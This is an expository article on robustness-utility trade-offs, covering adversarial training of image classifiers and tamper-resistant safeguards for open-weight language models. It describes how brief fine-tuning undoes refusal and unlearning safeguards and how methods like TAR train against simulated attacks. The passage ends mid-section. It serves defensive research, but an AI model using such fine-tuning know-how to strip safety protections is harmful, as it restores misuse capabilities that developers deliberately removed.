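# Robustness-utility trade-offs in adversarial training and in tamper-resistant models

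## What robustness and usefulness mean for inputs and for weights

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps working as its developer intended while someone tries to make it fail. A model trained to withstand attacks tends to do its ordinary work somewhat worse than a similar model without that training. Researchers call this a *robustness-utility trade-off*. The best-studied case is the image classifier, which an attacker can fool with changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. A newer case is the language model that anyone can download, because an attacker can leave the input alone and retrain the model until its safeguards no longer work.

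### Classifiers, loss and fine-tuning

An image classifier takes a picture, in the form of a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". The label depends on the model's *weights*, the many numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a *loss*, a function that is small when the model gives the correct label with confidence and large when it does not. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in many small steps:

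$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here, $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The more sharply the loss bends as the weights change (its *curvature*), the smaller the steps must be. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) try to use this limit against attackers in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*.

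Language models learn the same way, except that the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. *Fine-tuning* continues gradient descent on a finished model with a new, usually much smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original training, which makes it attractive both to companies adapting a model to their own documents and to attackers.

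### Attacks on inputs

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change to each input. The change must be limited, because an attacker who could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck would always succeed. This limit is called the *perturbation budget*, written ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with fixed budgets. In its most familiar setting, the attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range in the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and by up to 4/255 in the larger ImageNet photographs. Changes within these budgets should not alter the true label.

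Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for a network of useful size, because it requires checking every allowed change to each input. Evaluators instead run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that these attacks missed.

### Attacks on weights

Anyone can download and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can disable any filter shipped with such a model, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards therefore have to be built into the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or apply *unlearning*, which aims to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. *Tampering* means changing a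 released model's weights or internal activations, most often by fine-tuning. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning have repeatedly undone these safeguards.

The attacker may move the weights any distance and is limited only by training steps, examples and computing time, so this setting has no close equivalent of ε. *Tamper resistance* therefore measures how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call resistance strong if no amount of fine-tuning pushes the model past a set threshold of harmfulness, and weak if crossing the threshold takes at least a certain number of steps. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, which leaves weak resistance as the practical goal. Here too, failed attacks do not prove safety, which would require a *certificate*,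 a proved lower bound on the effort that any attack of a stated kind needs.

### The two training objectives

*Adversarial training* trains a model on the attacks that currently hurt it most, so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

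The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest while keeping its size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ within the budget ε. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this loss over the data, and the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two searches.

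Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to weights with a method named TAR. In place of an altered image it uses a *simulated fine-tuning attack*, a short fine-tuning run that the defender carries out during training in order to train against it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

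The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed, so minimizing it keeps the attacker's loss on the harmful task high even after fine-tuning.

| Role | Attack on inputs | Attack on weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender adjusts | weights $\theta$ | weights $\theta$ |
| What the attacker changes | the input $x$, by adding $\delta$ | the weights, which become $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ |
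| Limit on the attacker | $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$, a change no larger than the budget | $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$, a set of short fine-tuning runs |
| Loss after the attack | $L$, high if the model misses the label $y$ | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, high if the harmful skill has come back |
| Data for that loss | $\mathcal{D}$, ordinary labelled images | $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, text on the harmful subject |
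| Term for ordinary performance | none | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$, on harmless text $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ |
| Balance between the aims | no explicit weights | $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ |

In the formula for inputs, the attacker's term is a maximum over every attack the budget allows, so a low value would rule out all of those attacks if training could reach it. In the formula for weights, the term is an average over the fine-tuning runs the defender chose to simulate, so a low value does not guarantee robustness to a run with different data or a different learning rate.

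The two objectives also differ in how they protect ordinary performance. The input objective doesn't need a separate term for it because the allowed changes include no change at all. The worst-case loss on an image is therefore never smaller than the ordinary loss, so lowering the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the ordinary loss. Robustness can still worsen ordinary performance, since the weights with the lowest worst-case loss need not be those with the lowest ordinary loss. The first term of the weight objective doesn't bound the ordinary loss in this way. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a defender could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. The weight objective therefore includes $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$, which penalizes the model for predicting harmless text badly and for drifting from its earlier internal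 activations on that text.

### Two kinds of usefulness

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ scores the weights as the developer releases them, so it does not measure whether protection makes the model harder for an honest user to fine-tune on a new task. *Release-time capability* is how well a protected model performs on ordinary tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. *Benign fine-tunability* is how well and how fast it learns a harmless new task, compared with the unprotected model. Rosati and colleagues call these "stability" and "trainability". For trainability, they require the protected model to reach a similar score on a harmless dataset in nearly the same number of steps as the unprotected model.

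They treat trainability as optional, since a model that could learn nothing new would still resist attack. But they expect that people who only want to do harmless training would then feel pressure to remove the defence. By 2026 trainability had become part of the goal, with Nguyen and colleagues defining immunization as making harmful fine-tuning harder while preserving both general capability and adaptation to benign tasks. The "benign fine-tuning" tests in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measure whether a safeguard survives a user's harmless training, not how well the model learns from that training.

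Input-robust classifiers normally have to meet only the release-time standard. Croce and colleagues list standard accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and extra training data for each model on their leaderboard, but no score for later fine-tuning. This is reasonable because the attacker alters pictures and leaves the weights alone, so the defence doesn't need to obstruct learning. A defender of open weights has to obstruct gradient descent on harmful data without obstructing it on other data, even though honest users and attackers run the same algorithm.

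### What the WMDP and MMLU tests measure

Much of the evidence on tamper resistance comes from two multiple-choice tests. *Forget accuracy* is accuracy on knowledge the defender wants removed, and *retain accuracy* is accuracy on knowledge the defender wants to keep. Researchers commonly measure forget accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the hazardous facts themselves would help attackers. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist in misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan.

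Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. A forget accuracy of 35% or 40% on the full test may therefore reflect little more than good guessing. They also built stricter subsets, including one limited to questions that other models could not guess from the options alone.

MMLU is used to measure the knowledge a model should retain. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, using exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing again yields 25%, and they estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the subjects closest to the forbidden one and average over the others. That average can hide damage to related knowledge, because a model might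 keep its history and law but lose school biology that is close to the forbidden material. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects furthest from their target. Neither test covers fluent writing or extended conversation.

The 25% floor also affects how large a loss looks. TAR's biosecurity model scored 54.7% on retained subjects, compared with 67.3% for the unprotected model. The drop is 12.6 points, or about 30% of the unprotected model's margin over guessing.

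### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a developer builds four versions of the same model and gives each two scores from 0 to 100, one for usefulness on ordinary tasks and one for robustness against a fixed set of attacks. The scores are invented.

| Model | Usefulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A (unprotected) | 95 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 40 |
| C | 82 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 35 |

Moving from A to B lowers usefulness by 5 points and raises robustness by 35. Moving from B to C lowers usefulness by another 8 points and raises robustness by 20. Switching between any two of the three improves one score but lowers the other, so the best choice depends on how much the developer fears an attack. Together the three form the *trade-off frontier*, the set of best achievable pairs of robustness and usefulness.

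Model D is not on it, because B and C are each both more useful and more robust. D is 10 points less useful than B and gains no robustness in return, so that loss is a defect of the method that produced D, and switching to B recovers the 10 points without reducing robustness. A developer who had seen only A and D might conclude that gaining 30 points of robustness requires giving up 15 points of usefulness, but the loss required in this table is smaller.

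Models like D occur in real experiments. In the biosecurity tests of Tamirisa and colleagues, the initial safeguard on its own, without adversarial training, had a retain accuracy of 59.7% and a forget accuracy after attack of 61.6%. The model with $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} = 1$ was better on both, at 62.5% and 39.9%. Raising $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ to 4 lowered the two accuracies to 54.7% and 35.2%. This trades some usefulness for robustness, though perhaps it is a poor trade given how much guessing can contribute in that range.

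The measured loss of usefulness also depends on which unprotected model is the baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) observes that papers on robust classifiers rarely report this baseline, and computes the gap for 186 published models. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the 8/255 budget, standard accuracy was on average 12.0 points lower than that of the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary classifier with the same or a closely related architecture. More than a third of the 12.0-point gap therefore came from comparing different architectures.

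### Three strengths of claim

The claim that robustness reduces accuracy can mean that one method loses accuracy, that every known method does, or that no possible method could avoid the loss. Each of these claims requires a different kind of evidence.

A careful experiment can show that one method makes a model less useful. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR lowered retain accuracy by an average of 10.6 points over three subject areas. This result is for TAR on one model with eight billion parameters, at the settings they chose.

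The claim that every known method of adding robustness reduces usefulness needs a survey to support it, and one exception would refute it. Bunzel found a matched baseline for 184 of the 186 robust classifiers, and only two of those classifiers scored above their baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Margins that small could easily come from a better training recipe or an imperfect match, so the pattern is strong, but it describes only the models people had built by then. For language models, Casper and colleagues write that when post-training techniques withstand repeated fine-tuning, this "tends to come with major tradeoffs" in general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the data before training began, and saw no loss in unrelated capabilities.

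Only a proof can show that every possible method must give up some usefulness to gain robustness, and a proof holds only under its assumptions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial classification problem in which one feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly informative. The paper proves that any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy once the attacker can change inputs enough to reverse the weak features. The result covers every architecture, every training method and any amount of data, but it applies to photographs only if they resemble the artificial problem in the relevant way. For weights, Casper and colleagues said in March 2026 only that post-training methods "might" face fundamental limits in removing some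 kinds of knowledge.

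## 2017 to 2019: robust image classifiers lose accuracy, and a proof that some must

Mądry and colleagues published some of the earliest measurements of how adversarial training affects accuracy. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Ordinary networks classified over 90% of unaltered images correctly in both sets, but got almost every image wrong once an attacker had altered it. Adversarial training restored much of the lost accuracy on altered images, but networks trained this way made more mistakes on unaltered ones.

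### Accuracy with and without adversarial training

Adversarial training needs an attack that is both strong and quick, because the attack has to run on every batch of training images. Mądry and colleagues chose *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which leaves the weights alone and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta; x_k, y))\big)$$

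Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The loss has many local peaks within the budget, so PGD might stop at a low one and miss a change that raises the loss much more. In a test with 100,000 restarts on each of a few images, the peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, which suggests that more restarts would gain little.

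Their MNIST budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8/255 of the full range, and they used a small network and one with layers ten times as wide.

| Data and network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.2% | 6.4% (one-step attack) |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
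| CIFAR-10, small network | adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Standard accuracy on MNIST fell by 0.4 points, even though the budget was much larger. Digits are unusually easy to protect because most of their pixels are close to pure black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which compared a pixel's brightness with a threshold. Such a filter removes small changes and keeps most of a digit's shape. The same method does not work for photographs, because much of their content is in intermediate shades.

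On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered the small network's standard accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide one's by 7.9, so part of the small network's loss came from its size. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the training images, not just the images themselves. The smallest MNIST networks could not learn such a boundary and gave the same answer for every image under PGD training, although ordinary training made them accurate.

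The strength of the training attack also mattered. A wide network trained only against a one-step attack reached 90.3% standard accuracy and 95.1% accuracy against that attack, but 0.0% against PGD. Anyone who tested it with only the one-step attack would have concluded that robustness barely reduced standard accuracy.

### Larger budgets and larger losses

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with several limits on attack size. For the results below, they tested each robust network against attacks of the same size as those in its training.

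| Data | Budget ε | Standard accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 0.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

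The ordinary networks had a standard accuracy of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, training networks to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points. Raising the limit to 4/255 lowered it by another 3.1 points, and raising it to 8/255 by another 7.0. On MNIST, the smallest limit caused no loss. The same pattern appeared when the limit applied to the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

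Adversarially trained networks might have lower standard accuracy simply because they train only on attacked images. To check this, Tsipras and colleagues trained further networks on batches that were half ordinary and half attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, still 7.5 points below the ordinary network, and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

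### When robust training helped

Whether adversarial training raised or lowered standard accuracy depended on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with many of the original ImageNet classes merged into broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". With very few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with enough of them the robust networks had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones.

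They explain the benefit as a form of *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training images. A network trained on few examples may rely on accidental patterns, and training on worst-case copies of each image discourages that. The benefit was weaker on the photographs, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for those tasks.

In these experiments, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks widened as the training data grew. This complicates the explanation that robust networks lose accuracy only because they have too few images to learn from, since one would then expect more data to narrow the gap. The experiments stopped at the size of the standard training sets, so they don't show what would happen with many times more images.

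### An artificial problem with an unavoidable loss

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the two goals themselves were in conflict, and that no improvement in training would remove the loss. Their artificial classification problem, which shows that such a conflict is possible, is simple enough to analyse completely. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak features:

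$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, which is at least one half. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, which is shifted slightly from zero toward the true label $y$.

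Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only about 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 largely cancels their random parts. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. If $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

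An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This moves the feature's centre from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, where it would be for the opposite label. The weak features' average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

### The proof

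These numbers show that one accurate classifier is fragile. The theorem extends this to every accurate classifier, including those that combine the strong and weak features.

Let $t$ be the label whose bell curves the weak features follow. On unmodified inputs, $t$ is the true label. On attacked inputs, it is the wrong one. The attack also changes how often the strong feature agrees with $t$:

| Inputs | Strong feature agrees with the weak ones | Strong feature disagrees |
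|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Attacked | $1-p$ | $p$ |

The proof needs only two numbers to describe a classifier. Let $u$ be the probability that its prediction contradicts the weak features when the strong feature agrees with them, and let $v$ be the same probability when the strong feature disagrees with them. Both are averaged over the two labels.

On unmodified inputs the weak features follow the true label, so answering against them is always a mistake. The standard error is therefore

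$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

On attacked inputs the weak features follow the wrong label, so answering against them is always correct. The accuracy under this attack is

$$(1-p)\,u + p\,v$$

Suppose that standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, which means that the first expression is at most $\delta$. Because $p$ is at least one half, $1-p$ is no larger than $p^2/(1-p)$, and so

$$(1-p)\,u + p\,v \;\le\; \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u + p\,v \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\,u+(1-p)\,v\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

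The worst allowed attack is at least as damaging as this one, so robust accuracy is also at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. The same bound holds for any budget above $2\eta$, since the attacker can still use the smaller shift.

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 \times 0.95/0.05 = 0.19$, or 19%. The factor of 19 arises because the features disagree on 5% of unmodified inputs but 95% of attacked ones. A classifier with at most 1% standard error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements on unmodified inputs. If it does the same under attack, it is correct on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs where the features disagree, which is 19% of all attacked inputs.

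A classifier that ignores the weak features and reports the sign of $x_1$ has $u = 0$ and $v = 1$. It is correct 95% of the time, both on unmodified inputs and under attack with any budget below 1. This matches the bound at $\delta = 0.05$, so the bound cannot be lowered at that point. In this problem, accepting 95% standard accuracy instead of 99% can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%.

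This bound holds even if the classifier's designer knows the exact probabilities. The proof requires the strong feature, $x_1$, to be imperfect. If $p = 1$, a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone has perfect standard and robust accuracy, so there is no trade-off. The proof also covers only changes to the input, so it does not by itself limit defences against changes to the weights.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a simple linear classifier's accuracy on this problem depends on how it is trained. When $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, ordinary training yields more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training yields $p$ on both. It sets the weight of each weak feature to zero, because the feature adds $\eta$ times its weight to the score for the correct answer on average, and an attacker can subtract at least twice that. A successful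 robust method should therefore lose standard accuracy in this setting.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) establishes a similar trade-off for simplified transformers, which learn a classification task from labelled examples in their input. The trade-off remains even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples, though the result again assumes that the data come from bell curves.

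### Splitting robust error in two

A designer who has to accept some trade-off may still want to choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a training method for this purpose called TRADES. It starts from an identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

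The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is 100% minus the robust accuracy. It is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. The *natural error* $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The *boundary error* $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across.

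The identity is true of every classifier on every dataset, so it doesn't imply that lowering one term must raise the other. Its use is that training can address the two terms separately. Zhang and colleagues minimize

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)+\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))/\lambda\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the prediction $f(X)$ on the unmodified image with the label $Y$. The second term compares $f(X)$ with the prediction on the altered image $X'$, and it is small if no allowed change affects the output much. Minimizing this term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term does not use the label, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues compares the prediction on the altered image directly with the label.

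The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which is nearly irrelevant when $\lambda$ is large and makes stability the main aim when $\lambda$ is small. Zhang and colleagues report their results by $1/\lambda$, which rises with the emphasis on robustness.

Minimizing the number of errors directly is computationally intractable, so training has to use a smooth substitute. They chose this loss because they proved that, for problems with two classes, a loss of this form bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no smaller bound of the same kind holds for every distribution of data. These proofs support the choice of loss, but don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. For problems with more than two classes, they describe their algorithm as a heuristic extension.

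### What the weighting parameter does

On CIFAR-10, with a medium-sized network and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| $1/\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

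Every increase in $1/\lambda$ raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, but later increases gained much less robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 1 gained 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.3 points of standard accuracy, while going from 1 to 5 gained 6.0 points and lost 5.3. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

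They also trained the type of wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used. An ordinary network of this type had a natural error of 4.71%. The errors of three robust ones under a 20-step PGD attack were:

| Robust network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 1$ | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
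| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

Most of the remaining robust error is boundary error. These networks classify most unmodified images correctly, but a small perturbation can still make them misclassify many of those images. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 reduced boundary error by 11.2 points and increased natural error by 3.7 points.

The TRADES network with $1/\lambda = 1$ had slightly lower natural and robust error than the 2017 network. The 2017 network was therefore not on the trade-off frontier, and a small part of its accuracy loss came from its training method. The TRADES network's natural error was still more than twice that of the ordinary network.

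### Stronger attacks on the same networks

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a stronger test soon lowered them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of the 2017 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the TRADES network with $1/\lambda = 6$ fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, so TRADES still had the higher robust accuracy. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of the 2017 network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%.

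Several rival defences appeared to avoid the trade-off only because their testing was weak. One network with 92.82% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have put it far ahead of TRADES on both measures. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.93%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 networks from recent papers, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

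### The one-dimensional example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an even simpler example. The input is a number $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into strips of width ε and label the strips alternately negative and positive, starting with negative. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips.

The most accurate classifier follows the strips exactly and makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so this classifier fails on every attacked input. For example, an attacker can move $x = 0.05$, which is labeled negative, to 0.15, where the classifier outputs "positive". A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong on half of the unmodified inputs, but no attack can change its output.

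| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In this example, TRADES training would tend towards the first classifier as $\lambda$ grows and towards the second as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The second is more robust only in a technical sense, because it has learned nothing about the input.

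The trade-off in this example depends on how one scores an attacked input. At 0.15 the true label is positive, so the first classifier gives the right answer for the point it receives. That answer counts as wrong because robust error uses the label of the original point, 0.05. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes *relevant* changes, which alter the true class, from *irrelevant* ones, and defines a separate error measure that uses the true class after the change. By that measure the first classifier has no robust error and the conflict disappears. The example therefore proves a trade-off only for attackers who can make relevant changes, and the budgets for images are meant to exclude such changes.

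### Whether photographs resemble these problems

Tsipras and colleagues' problem has the same property in a milder form. With 10,000 weak features and $p = 0.95$, an unreversed strong feature favours the correct label by 19 to 1 after the attack, but the weak features typically favour the wrong one by tens of millions to one. Someone who knew the exact probabilities, but not that an attack had taken place, would choose the wrong label. By contrast, a person who looks at an attacked photograph of a frog still sees a frog. The theorem applies to photographs only if they contain patterns that are invisible to people, that an attacker can reverse within the budget, and that the best possible classifier needs for its last few percentage points of accuracy.

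Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in real data by training linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were very weakly related to the label. The robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly related pixels and then added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell, as the theory predicts. But a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of pixels, and the trade-off may result from that limitation. The convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues had high standard and robust accuracy on all ten digits, with a larger budget.

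Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same experiment on the reduced ImageNet gave 87.9%. The small changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

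This supports the part of the assumption about fragile but useful patterns, but leaves open whether a classifier could be as accurate without them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that very similar artificial problems have a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, which adversarial training finds and ordinary training does not. Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that their analysis "potentially explains" the loss of accuracy in practice. They added that existing networks might depend on fragile patterns, and lose accuracy without them, even if a perfect robust classifier exists.

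Neither artificial problem comes with measurements showing that it applies to photographs. The one-dimensional example requires inputs of different classes to lie within ε of each other. But Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images, images with different labels in four standard datasets are at least three times the usual ε apart.

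## 2018 to 2021: finite data and training methods as the cause of the loss

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to an artificial problem. From 2018, several groups argued that a classifier that is both accurate and robust does exist for ordinary photographs, but that training fails to find it because there are too few images or the training method is poor. If they are right, the accuracy loss in robust image classifiers should shrink with more data or better methods, whereas an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness would leave some loss however much data a developer collects.

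*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) started from the wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. The ordinary and robust networks both classified 100% of their training images correctly, and the robust one did so even under attack. The architecture could therefore be both accurate and robust on the training images, and the 7.9-point loss of standard accuracy appeared only on new images. This is a failure of *generalization*, which means performing as well on new examples as on the training examples.

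### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more examples than standard accuracy does. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes are centred at $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, and the learner has to estimate $\theta^\star$ from examples. The length of $\theta^\star$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical feature is centred about 1 away from zero. The noise $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

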